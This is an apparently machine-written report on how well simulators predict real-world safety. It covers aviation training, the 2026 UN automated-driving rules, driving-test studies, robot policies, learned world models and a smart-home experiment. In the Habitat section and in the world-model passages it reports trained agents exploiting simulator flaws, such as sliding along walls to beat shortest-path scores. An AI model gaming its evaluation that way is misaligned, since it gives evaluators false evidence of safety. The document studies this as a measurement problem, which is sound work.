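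Two days before that deadline, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that the software in its 737 MAX simulators could not reproduce some flight conditions, and said it had corrected the problem.

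According to press reports, simulators for the Boeing 737 MAX made the trim wheel too easy to turn by hand at high speed. Crews need this wheel to bring the nose back up once they have switched off the electric trim. A pilot who practised in such a simulator could have learned to count on a recovery that might be impossible in the aircraft. The flaw probably had little to do with the MAX crashes, since regulators allowed pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without a simulator session. But it shows that a simulator can reproduce the cockpit and normal flight accurately and still misrepresent the forces that matter in a particular emergency.

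### Where the comparison with learned agents is weak

Airline pilots have long experience of real aircraft, which they can use to question what they see in a simulator. Two of the six pilots who repeated American's exercise called full wheel and full rudder the worst method because it risked overcontrolling the aircraft, although their bank angles in the simulator did not show this risk. An agent trained only in that simulator would have had no other experience to draw on.

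Pilots also spend little time in any one exercise. The first officer of Flight 587 had this simulator training four times in just over three years. A learned agent may practise for millions of trials, so it has far more chances to learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Aviation's good record is therefore limited reassurance about the safety of learned agents, even if their simulators pass equally strict tests.

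The tests would also cover less of a learned agent's behavior than of a human pilot's. The FAA compares a simulator with the aircraft using control movements that human test pilots chose and considered safe. Most airline pilots fly in much the same way, so the comparison covers most of what they do. A learned agent might combine control movements in ways no test pilot tried, and could leave the validated envelope even on a calm flight.

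## Virtual driving tests as evidence for approving automated vehicles

The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which the United Nations adopted in 2026, require a manufacturer to argue that its simulator is accurate enough for the claims it supports. An official then decides whether to accept the argument. The rules set no threshold for accuracy, whereas aviation regulators set numerical tolerances for how closely a flight simulator must match the aircraft.

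### What the 2026 rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the rules on automated driving systems on June 24, 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) explains that the rules cover systems that let the driver look away from the road, even if the driver may have to take over later. Driver aids such as adaptive cruise control fall under other rules.

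The forum passed two versions because countries regulate cars under two separate agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, and takes effect in a country only through that country's own law. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that members are expected to start adopting some or all of the regulation, or explain in writing why they can't. According to an October 2026 paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, NHTSA was still collecting comments on voluntary guidance.

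Under both versions, the manufacturer must submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The main claim is that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. More specific claims support it, for example that the car stops for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Each of these needs evidence, which may include thousands of simulated runs, a few dozen runs with a dummy on a track, and records of what the car did near real children.

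UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the global version, requires virtual, track and road tests of automated driving systems (ADS). Virtual tests can cover many variations of a dangerous situation. Track tests use the real car with staged hazards, and road tests add unplanned traffic. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring its vehicles after they go into service.

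Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The meeting record appears alongside UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

### How officials judge the simulator

A driving simulator is usually a toolchain, a set of linked programs that model the car's motion, its sensors and the other road users. An amendment that UNECE published two weeks before the vote requires manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. According to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London of rFpro, a company that sells driving simulators, the draft also requires manufacturers to list their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical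 errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. An official should be able to trace each safety claim to the simulations behind it.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car stops for the child. It might limit the toolchain's scope to dry city streets at up to 50 km/h. To verify the software, it could halve the simulation's time step and check that the stopping distance hardly changes. To validate the model, it would brake a real car on a track from several speeds and compare the stopping distances with the simulated ones. If the real car needed more distance to stop, the manufacturer would have to explain why and show that its claim still held.

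London says the draft required quality in proportion to the risk, but no particular level of fidelity. London thinks it probably set no level because a simulator's accuracy depends heavily on how its users configure it, which makes toolchains hard to compare. An industry group is working on standard measures. London's employer stands to gain from demand for accurate simulators, but has no obvious reason to understate what the rules require.

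The European Union already had a similar assessment, and *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) includes an appendix of guidance on it. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU assessment as general and qualitative. It also finds that the EU rules and four other frameworks were designed to judge models one at a time, so they leave open how to judge several models working together.

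A stopping-distance calculation shows why this matters. A car travelling at speed v, which starts braking t seconds after the child appears and slows at a rate a, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2a).

Suppose the child appears 20 metres ahead of a car going 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second). The simulator assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, so the car stops in 11 metres. If the real camera takes half a second longer to recognise the child, the car needs 16.6 metres. If the camera is as fast as assumed but the tyres allow braking at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 15.7 metres. With either error alone, the car still stops in time, so a team checking each model separately might accept both. With both errors, the car needs 21.2 metres and hits the child at about 13 km/h.

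### What the rules leave to judgement

The people who assess the safety case have a good deal of discretion. *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE's proposal for the official guidance, would let an assessor ask the manufacturer for additional scenarios and use confirmatory tests to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's results. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), another proposal, would allow these tests to be virtual, as long as they stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. A virtual test in the manufacturer's own simulator can reveal false reporting or a badly chosen set of scenarios, but not an error in the simulator, because the error would affect both sets of results.

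The comparison with a human driver is also flexible. A proposed change to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, without ranking one approach above another. Two companies could therefore judge the same simulation results against different definitions.

Some details are still unsettled. A British paper from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them. In another paper, Japan asked for work on systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, because their results can be hard to reproduce and their mistakes hard to explain. Officials also want to use virtual testing under other vehicle regulations. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that a workshop in May still had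 to settle how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

This flexibility has a reasonable defence. A tolerance for image quality, for example, might be irrelevant to a car that relies mainly on radar, and manufacturers might focus on meeting a tolerance at the expense of safety. But an authority could still require manufacturers to set their own tolerances before they see the validation results, to prevent the later adjustments that critics of groundwater models complained about.

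### The same scenarios in simulation and on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated tests of a self-driving car with physical versions of the same tests. They wrote a short program that fixed the general situation but let details vary, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road and how long the pedestrian hesitated partway across. Software generated 1,294 test cases from this program and ran them in simulation.

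Tests of this kind can give a score as well as a verdict. If the car must stay at least s metres from the pedestrian, for instance, the score is

min over t of [distance(t) − s],

so a negative number is a violation and a small positive one is a near miss. Testers can then choose failures, near misses and comfortable passes to try on a track.

The team took seven cases to the track and ran them 23 times in total:

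| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

Of the eight runs that were unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track. Of the fifteen that were safe in simulation, fourteen (93%) were also safe on the track. A track run was therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe if its simulated version had been unsafe than if it had been safe. This makes the simulator very useful to a team deciding which scenarios to test during a few expensive days at a track.

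The results are much less useful for approving a car. One false clearance in fifteen is a risk of about 7%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends from 0.2% to 32%. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent when many were repeats of the same seven cases. The team also selected those seven deliberately, so the 7% doesn't apply to the other 1,287 cases. Results probably transfer better when the car stays far from the pedestrian than when it nearly hits them. If the car is travelling at 5 metres per second, a pedestrian who starts half a second late changes the gap by about 2.5 metres, which could turn a narrow pass into a failure or the reverse.

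Running the same tests in simulation and on a physical car is cheaper with a small car. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested driving software on a small physical car and on its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. They used ordinary driving, corrupted camera images and images designed to fool the software. Important differences between the two remained even though the twin was faithful. In some kinds of test, the simulated result carried over to the physical car, and in others the software's uncertainty in simulation helped predict what the physical car would do. An approval authority could use such findings to decide which tests have to be physical, but they would need to be confirmed on a full-sized car, because a model car has different tyres and much less momentum.

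A later study with a small car, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), added two intermediate kinds of test. In one, a physical car moved while its software received input from a simulated world. The other added virtual objects to the car's real camera images, which made the images more realistic than those in full simulation without putting anything at risk. Some failures still appeared in one kind of test but not in another.

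Few researchers measure whether simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies published since 2018. While 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, only 61 studies (26%) combined different kinds, such as measuring both the accuracy of the sensor data and the safety of the resulting drive. Three-quarters of the studies tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, most often by improving the scenarios, the other road users or what the car perceives. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reducing the gap in one of these areas doesn't establish that the verdicts would match.

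### Simulators that disagree

Different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. The same simulator can also give different results when someone repeats a test, for example because of small variations in timing. If a system fails a scenario in one run out of five, a single run will miss the failure 80% of the time, and three runs will all miss it about half the time. A manufacturer that reports one clean run of each scenario may therefore have missed failures that more runs in the same simulator could have revealed.

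One response is to use two simulators and trust only the failures that occur in both. In *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a lecture on this research, Stocco (2026) reports that when the search for failures used the simulators BeamNG and Donkey at once, 99% of the failures it found were valid, compared with 62% for BeamNG alone and 46% for Donkey alone. "Valid" here means that a failure wasn't peculiar to one simulator, so these results provide no direct evidence about real cars.

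Finding fewer false alarms saves engineers time, but an authority worries more about false clearances. For that purpose it would want a scenario to pass in both simulators before counting it as safe. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each clears a share p of the scenarios that fail in reality, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, both will clear

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p).

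If each simulator misses 10% of real failures (p = 10%), both miss 1% of them when their misses are uncorrelated and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. As with climate models, this correlation is hard to estimate without real observations, and simulators that use the same tyre models or image libraries may have many errors in common.

*SimFusion* (2026) combines simulators to save computing time. According to Stocco's lecture, a program learns from paired runs to predict when a fast, crude simulator will agree with a slow, detailed one. If the program predicts agreement with high confidence, it accepts the fast result. Otherwise, it runs the slow simulator too. This makes it practical to search more scenarios, but the result can be no more trustworthy than the detailed simulator, whose output is treated as correct.

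### Developers' claims of realism

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, announced in 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic. The company recreated real drives in simulation, let the same software drive both versions, and compared the truck's paths. This is a better test than checking whether the images look right, because it includes how the software responds to them. However, the figure measures how closely the paths match, not how often the truck would get the same pass or fail result in simulation as in reality. A 30-centimetre difference in the truck's path is harmless in the middle of a lane but could decide whether it hits a car parked on the shoulder. The comparison also requires a real drive to copy, and a company will have few real drives in which its truck nearly crashed.

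Waymo, which operates robotaxis, has used a different measure in a public competition for simulating traffic. Entrants receive about one second of recorded movement and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. They score well if the road users' actual behavior looks probable among those versions, based on their speeds, the distances between them and whether they stayed on the road. This tests whether simulated drivers behave like people, but it leaves out the car's sensors and doesn't measure whether a safety verdict is correct. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator based on a learned video model, which can generate scenes its cars are unlikely to have recorded, such as a tornado. Such scenes may well expose failures, but there is little to check them against.

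Realistic images can be a poor guide to how the driving software will behave. In another study covered in Stocco's lecture, Lambertenghi and Stocco used neural networks to make simulated images look more like photographs. They found that standard measures of image quality did not consistently match the software's behaviour. Measures adapted to a particular task, such as detecting vehicles or keeping to a lane, matched it better. A manufacturer validating its images should therefore test them with the software that will use them, and probably repeat the test when that software changes.

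### What simulation had covered before three failures

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The human operator, who should have intervened, was looking at a phone.

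The NTSB's report explains this design fault but doesn't establish whether Uber had simulated such a crossing beforehand. Even if it had, the test could have missed the problem. Many driving simulations give the planning software a correct list of nearby objects to save the work of simulating the sensors. In such a simulation, the pedestrian would always have been labelled as a pedestrian, so the error would not have occurred.

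The report includes simulations that Volvo, which made the car, ran after the crash to test what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber hadn't disabled it during automated driving. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is fairly good evidence that the braking system would have helped. It doesn't show that a simulation programme would have found the fault in advance, because Volvo's engineers already knew which situation to simulate.

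On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran the pedestrian over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact but dangerous when someone is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after this kind of collision.

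The published findings don't show what Cruise had simulated. Its engineers may never have thought of a person trapped under the car, or they may have tested the crash response while assuming that the software would identify the crash correctly. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Randomly generated traffic would seldom include an event that rare, so someone would probably have had to write the scenario deliberately.

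Waymo's cars also had trouble in a much more common situation, encountering a stopped school bus. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times that autumn. Waymo updated its software by November 17 and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The district reported further violations after the update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

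Waymo's recall filing describes no simulated tests with school buses, either before the original software went into service or before the update. A company with Waymo's resources probably did simulate stopped buses, but it may have modelled the flashing lights and stop arm poorly, or tested too few of the positions from which a car can approach. Waymo may also have tested the update only on recreations of the known incidents, which would show whether the update fixed those but not whether it would work in other encounters with school buses.

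These failures don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo reported that over the 127 million miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel by September 2025, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. But a car can have a much better overall record than people do and still keep breaking one important rule, so a safety case needs evidence for the claim about school buses as well as the overall average. This claim would be fairly easy to check on a track, where a real bus can stand with its lights flashing while the car approaches from different directions.

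*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, from UN News, reports that the UN rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after deployment. If an authority received reports that vehicles had illegally overtaken 19 school buses, it could ask whether the vehicles had passed the manufacturer's simulated tests of the same situations. If they had, the authority would know of 19 false clearances and have good reason to doubt the simulator's other results for school buses.

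## Robots and smart-home agents tested in simulation and then physically

Small robots and household devices are much cheaper to test than cars, and a failed trial rarely hurts anyone. Researchers can therefore repeat hundreds of simulated trials physically and count how often the results agree. The rate of agreement depends on what they count as success and on whether the agent learned its behaviour in the same simulator used to test it.

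### Navigation agents that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran an early comparison of simulated and physical tests. They placed cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, scanned it in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat, the simulator used in a 2019 navigation competition. Nine agents trained entirely in simulation steered a small wheeled robot between the same points in the real room and in its simulated copy. An agent succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulator could repeat them in under a minute.

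With the competition's settings, nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.60 for efficiency scores, which also reward short paths, but the simulator still put 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

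Much of the gap came from a simulator error that the agents had learned to exploit. An agent that hit a wall in Habitat slid along it instead of stopping. The simulator measured the slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through an obstacle, so an agent could score better than the shortest possible route allowed. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something. One agent that had trained with sliding scored 0.80 for efficiency in the simulator and 0.58 on the robot, and fell from joint second place to sixth.

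Kadian and colleagues mention similar cases from other simulators. Simulated creatures evolved to be tall and fall over instead of learning to walk, and hide-and-seek agents "surfed" on top of obstacles.

The team then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, each at eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, to find the settings that gave the highest correlation. The best settings were no sliding and no movement error, which raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for efficiency. The number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five.

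But Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine agents and real runs that they then used to report the improvement, so 0.84 measures how well the retuned simulator fits those runs. They did not test it on new agents. Overfitting is less of a danger here than in a river model with dozens of parameters, since the team tried only 22 combinations. They also had an independent reason to turn sliding off, because the real robot can't slide. The other setting, for movement errors, is more doubtful because real robots do make such errors. The team took the result to mean that its model of them was probably wrong.

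Nine agents are also too few for a precise estimate. A correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.97, even without allowing for the search. Cross-validation, leaving out one agent at a time, would have been a fairer test, but it still wouldn't show what happens when someone trains a new agent in the retuned simulator. The new agent might exploit an error that none of the nine had.

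These figures compare the scores themselves, whereas rank correlation compares only their order. It equals 1 if the simulator gets the whole order right and −1 if it reverses it. Calculated from the published efficiency scores, it is about 0.70 before the retuning and 0.90 after. The original simulator was therefore a fair guide to which agent was more efficient, but a very poor guide to how often each would reach its goal.

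### How well simulators rank current robot policies

Most recent comparisons involve robot arms. The policies controlling them take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon in the bowl", and choose how the arm moves. They usually learn from recordings of people operating real robots, so they have had no chance to learn a simulator's flaws. But a good policy may fail in the simulator only because the images look unfamiliar.

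Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a simulator called SIMPLER to estimate how robots would perform in the real world. They put photographs of the real surroundings behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed recorded movements. In about 1,500 test episodes with two kinds of robot, simulated and real performance correlated strongly. Li and colleagues wanted to show developers quickly whether a policy was improving, and said they did not mean to replace real tests.

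SIMPLER has done less well with later policies. *AutoEval* (2025) found that its results sometimes matched reality closely, as with opening a drawer, but not reliably. In simulation, one policy did very badly at putting an eggplant in a sink, but it often succeeded on the real robot. SIMPLER's background photographs also work only with a fixed camera. Jain, Zhang and colleagues point out in *POLARIS* that this rules out most recent policies, which use a camera on the robot's moving wrist.

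*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer simulators, using five policies and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers changed the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled, and computed the rank correlation between simulated and real success for each kind of change:

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
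|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real robot's perfectly when the instructions were reworded, but was no better than chance when the appearance changed. The policy that coped best with a changed appearance on the real robot came fourth in the simulator, and the one that coped worst came second. A developer who had checked VLA-Arena only with reworded instructions would have trusted it far too much.

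With only five policies, a random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had five real runs per task for each kind of change, or 45 in all. At that sample size, two policies with true success rates of 45% and 55% would come out in the wrong order about one time in six, so chance in the real runs probably explains some of the disagreement with the simulators.

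*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) did best in this comparison. Its developers adjusted 14 numbers for the friction and inertia of the simulated arm's joints until it retraced three recorded movements. They then compared nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real runs in a scene they had not used before, and found a strong correlation between the scores. However, the scores included partial credit. A policy told to put an object in a box earned a fifth of the marks for each of five stages, from reaching the object to getting it inside. A robot that dropped the object at the last moment could still score 80%, so the correlation doesn't show that the simulator predicts which runs will fail.

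Training policies on data from a simulator can make the simulator's ranking of them more accurate. In the 2026 comparison, the researchers gave each policy a little extra training on demonstrations recorded in REALM, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse than with no extra training at showing which changes hurt the policies most on real robots, perhaps because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

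Jain and colleagues also use a small amount of extra training. This is reasonable for choosing between policies but a problem for certification, because the tested policy is no longer the one that will control the robot. Certification would also require showing that the extra training hadn't hidden a dangerous behavior.

### Reading a high correlation

Several teams report higher figures for their own simulators. Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of real rooms from short videos and found an average correlation of 0.83 between simulated results and 600 real runs. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real runs, but its results for opening and closing things are less certain because they rest on fewer real runs. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.74 across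 all tasks.

A high correlation can hide bad rankings if it combines several tasks. Take two policies with these invented results:

| | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, policy A | 90% | 80% |
| Easy task, policy B | 80% | 90% |
| Hard task, policy A | 20% | 10% |
| Hard task, policy B | 10% | 20% |

The correlation across the four rows is 0.96, yet the simulator ranks the wrong policy first for both tasks. The correlation is high because the simulator correctly predicts which task is easier, which was obvious without a simulator.

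*H2RBench* (2026) shows why researchers combine tasks anyway. It compares only four methods on each task, which makes rank correlations unstable, so its main correlations use all 16 combinations of method and task. It also reports the ranking error within each task, which would reveal the fault in the table above. Li and colleagues introduced this measure, and DeepMind later used it.

Similar success rates can also come from different behaviour. One policy in the X2Real tests put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in simulation than in reality. If the simulated robot lifts the spoon from above and the real one drags it across the table, the robot could avoid a nearby glass in the simulated test but knock it over in the real one.

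### Learned world models as simulators

The robot simulators described so far rely on physics engines. Other simulators are learned, and roboticists call them world models. In a typical test with a world model, the policy chooses a movement, the model generates the next few frames of video, and the policy responds to those frames. This cycle repeats until the test ends.

World models make it easy to create new tests, because a developer can edit a photograph instead of building a 3D scene. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to pictures of a robot's table. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. The video model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would harm the best policy's performance most and that soft toys lying nearby would harm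 it least. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, an object included in its training, so the policy may fail with unfamiliar objects because it favours familiar ones.

These tests lasted only eight seconds each, and people had to score them by watching the videos. In some videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Jain and colleagues found that the openly available video models they tried simulated physical contact poorly and so gave poor estimates of how well policies would perform.

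In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a world model's realistic images may hide errors in physics or cause and effect. Sedlacek and colleagues add that a tester can't precisely set an object's mass or the lighting in a world model, which makes it hard to change one thing at a time.

The hardest part to check is how the model responds to unusual actions. A world model learns

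p(o′ | o, a),

the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a. As with the video models trained on human driving, this estimate is reliable only for actions that were common in the recordings. Oefinger and colleagues call the rest the action-coverage gap.

Suppose the drivers in a set of recordings hardly ever accelerate towards a stationary car unless it is about to move off. A model trained on these recordings may learn that the car ahead pulls away when the car behind accelerates. An agent that wrongly accelerates towards a stopped car could then pass the simulated test because the other car moves out of its way. More recordings of careful drivers wouldn't correct this, and collecting the missing data would mean driving at stationary cars.

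Training an agent inside the model makes the gap more dangerous. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, much as Habitat's agents learned to favour sliding. They also warn that a world model provides weak evidence if it is not independent enough of the agent it tests. If both learned from the same recordings, both may lack experience of the same hazard.

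### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should pass, in order, before anyone counts its verdicts as evidence of safety:

| Level | What the developer must show | What a simulated pass is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Nothing |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | Little, because the model responds to the agent but may respond wrongly |
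| L2 | Responses match real behaviour within a stated range of conditions and length of run, and the model refuses tests outside it | Valid within that range |
| L3 | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the agent caused a failure at or beyond the edge of the range | Still nothing outside the range, but failures there are visible |
| L4 | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality within the range | Evidence of safety |

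The range in L2 is a validated envelope. Unlike a machine's operating limits, which engineers design, it depends on which situations and actions the training data happened to include, so the model needs a statistical method for detecting unfamiliar ones. According to Oefinger and colleagues, no general procedure for this exists yet.

The tests of the lower levels used two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Each model received 50 commands for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping, for a total of 400. A separate program then worked out the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

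| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video in appearance (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres carried out | 33% | 54% |
| Average error in the car's path | 4.6 m | 2.4 m |
| Time before the average path error exceeded half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista also scored higher on an image-quality measure that gives more weight to motion. A buyer comparing only the videos would have chosen Vista, although Epona followed commands better on every measure.

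Both models pass L1 because they do better than guessing among eight manoeuvres, which would be right 12.5% of the time. This is a low bar, since Vista passed despite carrying out the wrong manoeuvre in two-thirds of the tests. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, and a safety test often depends on whether the car stops. Even the longer time limit leaves little time for such a test, since braking hard from 50 km/h takes about 1.7 seconds plus reaction time.

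Two models are too few to show how often image quality and accuracy in following commands diverge. The models also differed in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't reveal the cause of the divergence. The program that read the videos misjudged about 6% of manoeuvres and had an average path error of 0.8 metres on real footage. These errors are too small to explain the differences between the models. Oefinger and colleagues did not compare the models' responses with real physics or check whether the models could reject unfamiliar tests, so neither model has passed L2.

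The ladder's top level, L4, may also be too easy to reach. It requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes, but that correlation can be high even when many agents that pass in simulation fail in reality. An authority using the ladder for approvals would do better to require a limit on these false clearances at L4.

### A smart home where the simulator passed every light

Zhan and colleagues measured false clearances directly, using a home with smart lights, door sensors and a camera. They were interested in agents that control more dangerous devices, such as a space heater on a smart plug, but they used lights because it would be unsafe to rehearse failures with a heater.

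In the main trials, a fixed plan sent a command to switch a light on or off, waited for a set time and checked the result. The shortest wait was 0.05 seconds. The team ran the same plan in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in the real home. SimuHome passed all 240 light trials, but the real result depended on what the team counted as success:

| What the team checked | Real failures among the 240 simulated passes |
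|---|---|
| Completion: the software's reply showed that the command had finished | 240 |
| Reported state: the software's record was right at the time of the check | 20 |
| Visible effect: the camera saw the change at the time of the check | 42 |
| Settled state: the light was right once everything had settled | 0 |

The false clearance risk was therefore 100%, 8%, 17.5% or zero for the same set of runs. A single figure for "task success" would not have shown this variation. The settled-state result is good evidence that the lights in this home eventually carry out commands. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate is at most about 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

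The visible failures all occurred when switching a light off, and only with waits of up to a quarter of a second. The simulator registered the light as off while the camera still showed it on. This mismatch would be unimportant for a bedside lamp, but it could matter if an agent tells someone a heater is off, or starts the next step, as soon as the software registers it as off.

Other mismatches lasted much longer. After someone switched on a television without using the smart-home system, the software kept showing the old state, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds. During that time, an agent that checked only the software could have been wrong about whether the television was on.

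The team also checked the camera before each session, to make sure that the difference in brightness between on and off was large compared with the normal variation in the image. They excluded several sessions that were ruined by bright sun, dusk or changes in the camera's exposure. Counting a trial with an unreadable image as a success would have made the simulator look better than it was.

Zhan and colleagues then compared 160 of the physical trials with the verdicts of a second simulator, S5-HES. S5-HES runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it couldn't give a verdict on the 40 trials with a wait of 0.05 seconds. On the other 120, its verdicts all matched SimuHome's, including the wrong ones. Requiring a pass from both simulators reduced the risk of a visible failure from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it left a quarter of the trials without a verdict.

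The pattern also appeared with a live agent that used a language model to plan its actions. Of 32 trials that passed in the simulator, all failed the completion check in the real home, 12 failed the visible check and none failed the settled check. A different design of agent could not be scored because it took the expected action in only 23 of the 32 trials. It did something else in six and nothing in three.

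Paired trials with language-model agents are difficult in practice because the two results can't be compared if the agent acts differently in each world. In simulated tests, changing one agent's language model and the software that served it raised the share of trials in which its actions matched from 52–88% to 100%.

### Predicting which passes would fail

If false clearances follow a pattern, a tester could predict them without repeating every simulated test physically. Zhan and colleagues grouped their calibration trials by the kind of check, the type of action and the route that the command took through the home's devices. For a group with n simulated passes, k of which failed in reality, they estimated the risk as

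r = (k + ½) / (n + 1).

The extra terms stop a small group from producing a risk of exactly 0% or 100%. For example, five failures out of five give a risk of 92%.

They fixed these estimates in advance and tried them on a route that they had not measured physically, in which opening a door switched on a lamp. The clearances in this test came from the home's own software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The team compared forecasts using the Brier score, the average of

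(forecast risk − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so a lower score is better. The scores for visible failures were:

| Forecast | First cohort (3 sessions, 36 trials) | Second cohort (8 sessions, 96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the simulated pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Past failure rates for each route and wait, ignoring the kind of check | 0.162 | 0.200 |
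| Lookup table of how each device had behaved for each action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Zhan and colleagues' estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Assuming that a pass in simulation meant a pass in the physical test was the worst forecast in both cohorts. The team's estimates were more accurate in all eleven sessions than failure rates that ignored the kind of check. In the second cohort, they were also much better than a constant forecast of the true failure rate, 32%, which would have scored 0.219.

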